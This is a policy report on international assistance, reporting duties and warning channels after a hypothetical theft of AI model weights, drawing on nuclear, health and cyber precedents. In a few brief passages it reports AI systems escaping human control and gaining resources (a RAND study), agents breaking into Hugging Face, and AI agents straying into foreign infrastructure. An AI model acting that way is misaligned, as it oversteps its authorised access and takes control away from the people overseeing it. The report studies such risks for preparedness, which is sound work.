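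The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, lets a state ask any other party or the IAEA for help, wherever the emergency began. The same rule would suit stolen weights, since the victims may be far from the developer. The requesting state should say what kind of help it needs and how much. If it can't, the two sides work that out together. A health ministry facing an unfamiliar model would probably need that joint assessment.

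A state that receives a request must answer promptly, as under the sabotage paragraph of the Nuclear Material Convention, but it may refuse. Parties must also, "within the limits of their capabilities", tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could offer. At the end of 2024, 43 of the 129 parties had registered something, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). Many of the others may have little to offer, but a country can't include help in its plans if nobody has listed it. A register for AI would be even shorter, perhaps with a few developers, government AI institutes and forensic firms.

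The state that asks for help directs that help on its own territory, while the helpers' leader supervises their staff and equipment. Much of the help after a theft of weights would come over the internet, so an AI treaty would have to adapt this rule. The developer would control the model, and the victim would control the software being examined. They would need to agree in advance on who decides which flaws to report first.

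Help may be free, or the requesting state may have to repay the cost. A helper deciding whether to charge must consider, among other things, the needs of developing countries and where the accident began. If the same rule applied to AI, a state would have a reason to help for free when a theft from one of its companies endangered others. Unless it has opted out, the requesting state cannot sue the helpers over damage they cause on its territory, except for wilful misconduct. This protection also covers companies acting for the helping state, which would reassure an engineer whose emergency repair might crash a hospital's computers.

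Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the assistance they agreed on. That would protect the hospital's records and the developer's methods. But if the developer's engineers discovered how the thief got into one hospital, they might need permission before warning the next. An AI version should let helpers share whatever other victims need to protect themselves.

Countries have used this system regularly but not often. Between 2005 and 2019 the IAEA learned of 3,065 events that involved or might have involved radiation. It offered its services 124 times and sent 22 assistance missions, never more than three in a year, according to the annual figures in the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*. Most of the events were presumably too small to need foreign help, so the low number of missions doesn't mean the system failed.

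When the IAEA receives a request, it first assesses it and gives initial advice. It may then send a small fact-finding team, followed by specialists from other countries, some of whom can work from home (IAEA's *International assistance*). Lebanon received a mission after the Beirut port explosion in August 2020 (IAEA). The largest operation has been in Ukraine, which asked the IAEA and 31 of its member states for equipment after the Russian invasion (Nuclear Engineering International). By April 2025 the IAEA had organised 125 deliveries to 29 Ukrainian organisations (Modern Power Systems' *IAEA steps up assistance to Ukraine's nuclear industry*). Much of this help was meant to prevent an accident. Under a duty to assist, help could likewise arrive after a credible threat of model theft but before the weights are stolen.

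### What the chemical and biological treaties promise

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons also promise help to victims, and they differ mainly in who has to agree before it arrives.

Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to contribute in at least one of three ways, by paying into a fund, signing an agreement to supply help on demand, or declaring what help it could send. A party may ask for help if it believes that someone has used chemical weapons against it, or that another state's forbidden activities threaten it. States that have volunteered emergency help are supposed to send it within 12 hours of a request. The head of the treaty's organisation must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally finish it within another 72. The organisation's executive council then has two days to decide, by simple majority, whether to send more help.

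Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention commits parties to help another party that asks, but only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has endangered the party asking. Any of the five permanent members, including one suspected of the attack, can veto that decision. The convention also has no organisation to collect offers of help or send teams. No state has invoked the article.

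The chemical treaty is a much better precedent for stolen weights, because victims of a stolen model will need help within hours, long before anyone can prove who broke which rule. The treaty's one weakness here is that it covers threats only from states, so a similar AI clause would not cover the threat from a criminal gang that had the weights but had not yet used them.

### Planning before the emergency

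A treaty can make a government reply to a request for help, but the reply will be no use if nobody has planned what to offer. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in a RAND study of AI that escapes human control, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, and found gaps that would matter just as much after a theft. Governments and developers had no common way to analyse the danger and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Ordinary security tools might not contain the system, and containment could fail if the system had gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed. The study's recommendations include tracking large amounts of computing power and holding regular exercises, both of which would also help in a search for stolen weights. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026)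 links three levels of severity to particular scenarios, so that the response is in proportion to the danger.

Some European governments have since tried such exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had senior German, Dutch and French officials play ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model for cyberattacks. Halfway through, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost the influence they had through the first model's developer. A government facing a stolen model would be in much the same position.

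The officials in the exercise thought specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad warning or silence. But their agencies had never assessed how exposed the country's essential services were, so they couldn't tell whom to help first. They also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis. An exercise shows only what officials think would work, but these two problems would slow down a real response, and a government could fix both now.

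### The hypothetical theft over a month

In the hypothetical case, the developer is sure of the theft by nine on Monday morning.

In the first 24 hours, the developer disables the administrator's account, cuts the outgoing connections and copies its logs to a place the intruder can't reach. It calls its own government, which asks the two countries where the servers are to have the hosting companies preserve the disks, the working memory and the connection records. If the police there are quick, they may disconnect the servers the same day. Only a few dozen people need to know at this point, and a public warning would mostly help the thief.

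During the first week, the connection records should show whether the files have left the servers. If an insider put them there and nobody has downloaded them, the police may have stopped the theft in time, although they can't prove that no other copy exists. Meanwhile, the developer uses its own copy of the model to look for flaws in the software that hospitals use most, and sends the makers a short list of the worst ones. If a third country's health ministry asks for help on Wednesday, it would get an answer by Friday under the illustrative treaty clause. The most useful help it can get that quickly is a list of precautions that don't depend on fixing the software, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, closing unnecessary remote connections and keeping backups offline.

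By the end of the first month, the makers have fixed some of the worst flaws and the better-run hospitals have installed the fixes. If open-source projects work no faster than they did in the early weeks of Glasswing, most of the flaws reported to them are still unfixed. A gang that has had to find new servers and has fewer easy victims may have lost much of what it hoped to gain. If the investigation has led to a foreign intelligence service, the police have probably done all they can, and the hospitals' precautions are most of what the warning has achieved.

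## Do states and companies report when nobody can inspect them?

None of this help can begin until somebody who knows about the theft reports it. No state has yet owed another a warning about stolen weights, so the best evidence on whether a state would send one comes from older duties to report nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and cyberattacks. That evidence is biased because it includes only honest reports and failed concealments, so nobody can work out from it how often concealment succeeds.

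### Nuclear accidents

The Spokesman-Review's timeline puts the explosion at Chernobyl at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986 and the evacuation of the neighbouring city of Pripyat on the next day. Other governments received no warning. Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* describes how staff at Sweden's Forsmark power station found radioactivity on people passing a monitor on the morning of 28 April. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard of raised readings at about 10 a.m. and convened its emergency task force half an hour later. Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything was wrong, Time reported, until a newsreader in Moscow announced the accident in four sentences at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

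The Soviet Union broke no notification treaty when it stayed silent about the Chernobyl accident, because the Early Notification Convention did not exist until five months later. Chernobyl is therefore not evidence that notification duties fail. However, Moscow disclosed the accident only after another country's instruments had detected the fallout, and the theft of model weights leaves no similar physical trace for other countries to detect.

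In the autumn of 2017, when the convention had been in force for three decades, air-monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* describes an analysis of more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries. The IAEA asked 43 states in the region about the cause, and none reported an event. Weather models traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the state corporation that oversees Mayak, denied any accident there. Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia* reports that the Russian regulator and experts from an international inquiry inspected the plant and found nothing.

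Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, compared air filters from Vienna. The ruthenium in the filter from the week of the cloud matched a kind of spent fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses, from a Russian type of civilian reactor. They thought an accident at Mayak was the most likely source, though no country had accepted responsibility.

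If they are right, Russia gave the IAEA a false answer, or somebody at Mayak had misled the officials who gave it. Russia may still have complied with the convention, because it covers only releases that could matter for safety in another state, and the levels measured in Europe were too low to endanger anyone. The case is therefore weak evidence about compliance, but better evidence that a state can keep denying a release for years after foreigners have measured it.

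On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa killed five Rosatom employees. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that when the IAEA contacted Russia, it replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. This was a poor reason, since the convention does not exclude military reactors. Russia could have argued more plausibly that too little radiation had crossed a border to matter, or that the device was not a reactor. The IAEA's list of statements on the convention shows that the five nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, had also declared that they were ready to notify the IAEA of accidents voluntarily, yet Russia waited for the IAEA to ask.

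The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty had seven stations in Russia that sample the air for radioactive particles. By 13 August only two were sending data. The South China Morning Post reported that the two nearest to the explosion had stopped just before any particles would probably have reached them. Russian officials blamed network problems. A deputy foreign minister also said that sending the data was voluntary, and a spokesperson for the organisation told ABC News that he was right, partly because the treaty has never fully taken effect. Nobody has proved that Russia switched the stations off, but outsiders could not rely on instruments that the suspect controlled. They would have the same problem with a developer's security logs.

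States report more readily when the incident is routine and few people will read the report. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects voluntary reports of radioactive material outside official control, and only participating states and a few bodies such as Interpol can see them (IAEA (2025)). Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) lists 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before. The IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of earlier events.

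In 2025, 111 states reported nothing. Some presumably had nothing to report and others may have kept quiet, but the figures don't distinguish between the two. Most of the lost and stolen items, such as radioactive sources from industry or medicine, also do little harm to a government's reputation. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 359 of the incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, and that the number of successful sales is unknown. A government would find it much harder to report that one of its most valuable companies had lost its best AI model.

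### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, with 196 parties, contain the broadest duty to warn that states have accepted. The current system dates from 2005 and took effect in June 2007. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a state has 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, if the event may be an international emergency. It also has 24 hours to report a danger it notices in another country. The regulations do not provide for inspections or fines.

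*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measured the delays in 347 outbreaks. Discovery came a median of 20 days after an outbreak began, and the first public communication about it came a median of 32 days after. Outbreaks were discovered significantly sooner after the regulations took effect in June 2007, but there was no significant change in how soon the public heard about them. The regulations may have contributed little to the faster discovery, because the improvement was larger when the study divided the period at 2005, two years before the regulations took effect.

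These figures measure when the public heard, and a state can notify WHO confidentially before that. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* looked at notification itself and found that between 2017 and 2019 the time to detect an outbreak fell while the time to notify rose. Neither study can separate governments that were unwilling to report from those that were unable to. A health ministry can't pass on what a district hospital hasn't told it, and a government with frontier developers similarly depends on them to tell it about a theft. Domestic law can help with this part of the delay. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* found that a change in Dutch law had reduced reporting delays.

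The record in the Western Pacific is more encouraging. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, reviewed more than ten years of emails at WHO's regional office and found 89 notifications of possible emergencies. Every party in the region except Tuvalu had sent at least one. Practice seems to have helped. Five governments sent a notification on time in a 2011 exercise, and 21 did in 2015. But Li and Li both worked for the WHO office they were assessing, and the office's emails could not reveal an outbreak that a government had hidden.

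WHO can look into a possible health threat before a government reports it. Its staff can start from a news story or a doctor's online post and ask national authorities or WHO's country office about it. *Global public health intelligence* explains that they can then send a formal request to the state's focal point, an office that must be available at all times, and the state has 24 hours to respond. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states.

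Unofficial reports are worth using. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* found that outbreaks first reported by non-governmental sources became public an average of ten days earlier than those first reported by governments, though some of its comparisons were too small to be statistically reliable. Governments also usually answer enquiries. In the late 1990s, before governments had any duty to reply, WHO verified most reports within a few days and important ones usually within 48 hours, according to *Rumors of disease in the global village*. Li and Li found 13 formal requests in the Western Pacific, with evidence of a reply within 24 hours to eight of them. The true rate may be higher, because WHO's country offices handled many enquiries that never reached the mailbox.

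COVID-19, a much more damaging outbreak, also tested the procedure. According to WHO's timeline, its office in China noticed a public statement by the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia on 31 December 2019. WHO staff also saw a report on ProMED, an online service where health workers share news of outbreaks. WHO formally asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided some on 3 January, about a day late. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for having warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January, but it wasn't public until a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. On 20 January, a leading Chinese expert confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

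The 24-hour rule did not produce a prompt and full warning, though WHO's power to ask probably led China to share information earlier than it would have volunteered it. Some of the delay may have come from honest uncertainty about a new disease, and local officials may have withheld information from Beijing. China had done far better under the same rules in 2013, when it confirmed the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu on 31 March and notified WHO the next day.

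Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025)). The British government told the UK Parliament that they were partly meant to improve information sharing. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help states comply, but the committee cannot punish anyone and WHO still has no right to inspect. They bound every state that did not object by July 2025. The United States and a few other countries rejected them, mainly to assert their sovereignty over health security (South Centre (2025)). A similar opt-out rule would help an AI treaty gain members quickly, but it would not bind the country with the most frontier developers if that country objected.

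### Companies that hid cyberattacks

The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They summarise the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, an outsider revealed the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. In the other 86, the company said the attack had been too small to matter.

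Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 per cent in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56 per cent in the month after an outsider revealed one. The researchers conclude that companies hide the worse attacks and disclose the milder ones. Investors may have been partly punishing the silence, but two other measures also suggest that the hidden attacks were worse. An index of severity was 4.92 out of 10 for hidden attacks and 4.32 for disclosed ones, and reported losses averaged 1.81 per cent of the company's value for hidden attacks and 0.62 per cent for disclosed ones. Neither difference was statistically conclusive, and only 32 companies across the two groups reported a loss figure.

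The researchers also estimated how strongly investors suspect an attack when managers disclose one. Disclosed losses average 0.72 per cent, so if they are spread evenly from zero up to the largest loss that managers will admit to, that largest loss is about 1.44 per cent. Managers should disclose only when an admission would cost no more than investors' suspicions already do. The cost of those suspicions is the chance that the company is hiding an attack, as investors see it, multiplied by the average hidden loss of 3.56 per cent. Since 1.44 divided by 3.56 is about 0.4, managers seem to disclose when investors already think there is about a 40 per cent chance that an attack has occurred.

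The researchers think companies probably hid attacks because they feared lawsuits, which follow almost automatically when a company discloses an attack. A safe harbour would remove some of that fear. However, the study is about disclosure to investors, and a confidential report to a government agency would hurt a company's share price less. The study also leaves out hidden attacks that nobody discovered.

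Clearer rules seem to help. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares on undisclosed knowledge of a cyberattack where state law clearly required companies to report it than where disclosure depended on the managers' own judgement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, has since tightened its rules. From December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The deadline therefore still depends on a decision by the company, a problem that the FRONTIER Act's trigger for stolen weights avoids.

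### When silence pays

A simple model helps to compare penalties with safe harbours. Let R be the cost of reporting a theft, in lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment. Let q be the chance that outsiders discover a theft the company has hidden, D the cost to the company of being found out, and P the added penalty for having broken the duty to report. Hiding the theft costs q × (D + P) on average, so concealment pays when

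R > q(D + P).

Reporting pays only if q is greater than R / (D + P). The figures in the table are illustrative guesses, not estimates for any real company. The smaller penalty is the maximum the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow for one day, and the larger is that daily maximum multiplied by 180 days.

| Rule | R | D | P | Reporting pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | $500 million | $500 million | $2 million | 99.6% |
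| Large penalty | $500 million | $500 million | $360 million | 58% |
| Small penalty, safe harbour | $100 million | $500 million | $2 million | 20% |
| Large penalty, safe harbour | $100 million | $500 million | $360 million | 12% |

With the small penalty, a company that thinks only of money won't report a theft unless it is almost certain the news will come out. In this example, the safe harbour on its own encourages reporting more than the large penalty, because it reduces the cost of reporting from $500 million to $100 million. The safe harbour would have less effect if most of R came from customers leaving, since no law can make them stay. Keeping the report confidential would then matter more than protecting the company in court.

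Penalties have often been small. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for misleading investors about how a Russian hacking campaign had affected them. The largest fine, for Unisys, was $4 million.

A daily fine encourages a company to report on the first day but discourages it from reporting later, a drawback the table does not show. A company that has kept quiet for 100 days under a $2 million daily penalty may owe $200 million if it confesses, on top of the ordinary cost of reporting. Lawmakers could address this by sharply reducing the penalty for companies that come forward before anyone asks.

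Reporting also depends on the incentives of the executives who make the decision. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016, and Uber paid them $100,000 and told neither the people affected nor the regulators. New management disclosed the theft a year later. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the American states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime. The risk of prison will matter even to an executive who may not care much about P because they expect to have left before the truth comes out.

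A state that breaks a treaty on warnings pays no fine, so P is zero. A selfish government then gains by reporting only if q, the chance of being found out, exceeds R / D. If being found out would harm the state no more than reporting would, R / D is at least 1 and the government never gains by reporting. Nyonoksa roughly fits this case, because a full report would have revealed details of a secret weapon, while Russia lost little from suspicions that other governments already had.

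A state may be more willing to report a theft if it needs foreign help, which it can't get without admitting the theft. Suppose that reporting (R) and being caught hiding the theft (D) would each cost the state the equivalent of $500 million, but that police abroad could save it $300 million by seizing the thief's servers. The net cost of reporting is then $200 million, and reporting pays if the chance of being caught (q) exceeds 40 per cent. The prospect of losing future warnings could also change the state's decision. If other states would stop sending it warnings worth $500 million once they caught it, D doubles and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Nobody can measure embarrassment precisely in dollars, but the example suggests that a treaty offering help and future warnings could work without fines, provided that hidden thefts have a fair chance of coming to light.

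### What could replace inspectors

The chance of detecting a nuclear accident comes mostly from the physical traces it leaves. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas AI is essentially software and very hard to contain. The closest equivalent to a Swedish radiation monitor would be an outsider who happened to come across the stolen model.

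Such people would be more useful if they could report their suspicions to someone. The illustrative treaty clause gives no one a power like WHO's to act on unofficial reports, and this may be the most valuable thing it could borrow from the health regulations. A small international office could collect signs of a theft from researchers and companies, ask the government concerned about them and expect an answer within 24 hours. The government could still lie, as Russia may have done over the ruthenium. But lying is riskier than staying silent, because officials have to put the lie in writing and can't later claim they thought no other state was affected.

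The office could check some answers without entering a data centre. EpiCore, a network of volunteer health experts, checks reports of suspected outbreaks by asking members nearby what they know. Between 2018 and 2022 it sent 622 requests and got answers to 398, and in each year half of the answers came within about five hours (*Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats*). This method would be harder to use for weight theft, because hardly anyone outside a developer can see its logs, whereas a doctor outside a ministry can often see an outbreak the ministry is hiding.

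That makes insiders more important. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden theft and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, which is enough to make reporting worthwhile in the table's second row. With only five people it is about 23 per cent, which is enough only if there is also a safe harbour. In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues have the same employer, similar stock options and similar fears. A company that meant to hide a theft would also tell as few people as possible.

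Governments can offer insiders money as well as legal protection for reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, so under a similar rule an engineer could receive at least $36 million from the $360 million penalty. Rewards can't do much in a country whose government wants the secret kept. The police found Li Wenliang within days, even though he had warned only a private group of fellow doctors.

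Auditors could look for hidden thefts afterwards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers' information security and have the authority to pause development. For a duty to warn, a narrower audit might be enough. A developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's security logs with an outside body. The fingerprint would expose any later edits to the logs without revealing their contents. If a stolen model then turned up in an attack, auditors could establish what the developer's staff had been able to see and when. The audit would come too late to warn anybody, and it would miss anything the system had never recorded. Still, executives who knew such an audit was possible would have to raise their estimate of q.

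Reciprocity has worked well where the stakes are low. Li and Li found 237 events in which health offices volunteered information to their counterparts in other countries, mostly about ordinary infections such as tuberculosis and measles. Reciprocity would be a weaker incentive to report stolen models, because the United States would send most of the warnings and would lose little if other countries stopped sending theirs.

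Publicly accusing a state has had mixed results. After the Nyonoksa explosion, researchers in California used satellite images and ship-tracking data to argue that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile. The Kremlin's spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August, 13 days after the accident. Russia made no such admission about the ruthenium cloud, although the scientific evidence was stronger. Accusations over stolen weights would be harder to make, because proving that a government knew of a theft may require intercepted messages that the accuser would rather not reveal.

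A domestic duty to report would make it harder for a government to hide a theft. If only a developer's chief executive and one minister know about it, they can probably keep it secret. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the developer's lawyers and engineers, officials at the Department of Commerce and ten members of Congress from both parties would know within days, and the minister would have to trust all of them to keep the secret.

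## Which channels could carry a warning?

A government that decides to disclose a theft still has to work out whom to tell. In the hypothetical case, the developer's government wants two foreign hosting companies to preserve their records on Monday but may not know which office in either country can order that.

### What a channel needs

Someone has to be on duty to receive the warning. An office that opens 40 hours a week is closed for the other 128, so a warning sent at a random time has a 76 per cent chance of arriving when the office is closed.

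The recipient then has to know that the message is genuine. A forged alert could persuade a hospital to disconnect its own computers, or a police force to reveal what it knows about a suspect server. The sender can prove its identity by digitally signing the message with a secret key, and the recipient can check the signature against a public key exchanged beforehand. The recipient can also call the sender back on a number already on file, which is cruder but works well as long as nobody relies on recognising a voice, since AI can imitate voices.

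Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it doesn't help if the thief is already inside the developer's email system. The developer should therefore send its first notice from phones and computers with no connection to the network the thief broke into.

The recipient also needs to know who else may see the warning. Cyber response teams around the world use the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels messages by how widely they may be shared. Recipients may not share a red message with anyone else. They may share an amber one within their organisation and with clients who need it, a green one with other security professionals, and a clear one with anybody. A sender can put a server's address in a red attachment and a list of precautions in a green message, so that recipients can pass on the precautions quickly without revealing the address.

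Finally, whoever receives the warning must be able to act on it or reach someone who can, even at night. A technical team can't seize a server, and a diplomat may not know what to do with a list of network addresses.

### The channels that exist

No government built any of the channels in the table for stolen weights.

| Channel | Members | What it carries | Could it take a warning about stolen weights today? |
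|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI security institutes | Ten founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Research and methods for testing models | Informally, between people who know each other |
| EU AI Office | The EU's 27 states | Incident reports from developers | Yes from developers; with limits to countries outside the EU |
| National cyber response teams | More than 100 countries, including the US and China | Technical traces of intrusions, software flaws | Yes, but the teams cannot seize anything |
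| UN directory of cyber contact points | More than 100 states | Names and numbers of diplomatic and technical contacts | Yes, for finding out whom to call |
| 24-hour network of the Budapest Convention | About 80 states, without China or Russia | Requests to preserve data and help investigators | Yes, as a report of a crime |
| 24-hour network of the UN cybercrime convention | States that ratify it | Much the same | Only once 40 states have ratified |
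| Nuclear risk reduction centres | The US and Russia | Arms control notices and, since 2013, messages about cyber incidents | Yes, between those two governments |

The Budapest Convention's police network is the best of these channels for the two countries with the suspect servers, if both belong to it. Copying weights without permission is computer crime, so the officer on duty doesn't need to know what a frontier model is. Its Article 26 also lets one country send another information from its own investigations without a request, which is very close to a warning. The sender may attach conditions, such as confidentiality. But the convention does not require anyone to volunteer information, and the police may not think of telling hospitals. China and Russia have signed the newer UN convention on cybercrime, which the United States did not sign when it opened for signature in October 2025.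 Interpol's messaging system reaches police in nearly every country, but it doesn't come with the Budapest Convention's duty to preserve data.

National cyber response teams are better placed to warn potential victims, because they already send alerts to hospitals, banks and power companies. Many of them, including the American and Chinese teams, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association. Politics can affect membership, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In some countries the national team also works closely with the intelligence services, so a sender cannot assume that the team will keep technical details to itself.

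The AI institutes understand the danger best, but they work together mainly on the science of testing, so they would be more useful as advisers than as a channel for warnings. A response team that has just heard of a stolen model could ask its country's institute what such a model can do. Arnold and Llerena recommend the British institute in particular as a source of trusted expertise for American officials.

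Each participating state may list a diplomat and a technical official in the UN directory, which opened in May 2024. The UN sends them test messages every six months to check that they reply. Using the directory, a state with a warning would know whom to call, though a contact who answers scheduled tests may not answer in the middle of the night.

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) argued for adapting such arrangements before building new ones, on the grounds that AI was making attacks faster, more frequent and available to more people without changing their basic nature. Agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which weakens that premise, but an intruder's theft of weights is still a computer crime that the police and response teams would recognise.

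### Europe's Article 78

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office about a theft within five days. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential material in the information they receive. Under paragraph 5, the Commission and member states may share such material with regulators in other countries if this is necessary and the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that provides adequate protection.

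Arnold and Llerena see an opportunity here for the United States, because the AI Office may receive reports that American law doesn't require. They admit that a shared system would have upfront costs. It would also need a confidentiality arrangement in place before a theft, since officials are unlikely to negotiate one in a day. Paragraph 5 covers regulators, but police are usually the ones who most need a server's address.

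Under paragraph 4, however, the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission could therefore probably send any country a short warning describing the model's abilities and some precautions, and share the developer's secrets only with partners that have a confidentiality arrangement. Nobody has yet tested this reading in a case of a stolen model.

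### The nuclear risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up a centre in each capital, connected by a dedicated link and staffed day and night. The centres opened the next year. They mostly carry routine notices that arms control agreements require, such as advance notice of a missile launch. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. This routine traffic helps in an emergency because the staff know that the link works and can recognise an unusual message.

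In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration did so in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The centres could therefore carry news of stolen weights without any new equipment. But the 2016 message was a complaint to the suspected culprit, so it is little evidence about whether either government would share news of a common danger. China, the country that most people worry about in connection with AI, has no such centre with Washington.

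### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left export controls on chips out of the proposal. President Trump and President Xi agreed to a channel later that week, during Xi's state visit.

The commitment is one sentence long. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, in which the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI". The two governments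 also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Neither sentence defines an incident, names a contact office in either country, sets a deadline or gives a start date. The two countries agreed to create a channel but did not promise to send anything through it.

Bessent gave slightly more detail on 10 November, describing a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents and help prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he had not said whether it was working. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip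 War* reported that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent's main news afterwards was an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither article mentions the incident channel, and nothing public shows that it has opened.

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of the channel. One definition would probably exclude it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or property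 loss. In the hypothetical case, nobody has used the stolen model yet, so there would be nothing to report on Monday under this definition or under California's law.

The channel also seems designed for a different emergency. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines one country's AI agents accidentally getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. The government responsible would have a strong reason to call, to explain that it wasn't attacking. A government whose leading company has just lost its best model has less reason to call, and Trump has made his reluctance plain. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

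A direct line can carry a warning only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China declined a call that the American defence secretary requested in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

The prospects look better if the thief is a criminal gang. The Chinese ministry's list of outcomes also includes joint work against drug trafficking, in which the two countries' agencies had recently caught dozens of suspects. That suggests the two countries' police can cooperate on a case when both want an arrest. If a gang had put stolen American weights on a server in Shanghai, Washington would have to ask Beijing for that kind of help.

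### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but told the public that there was no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

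Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

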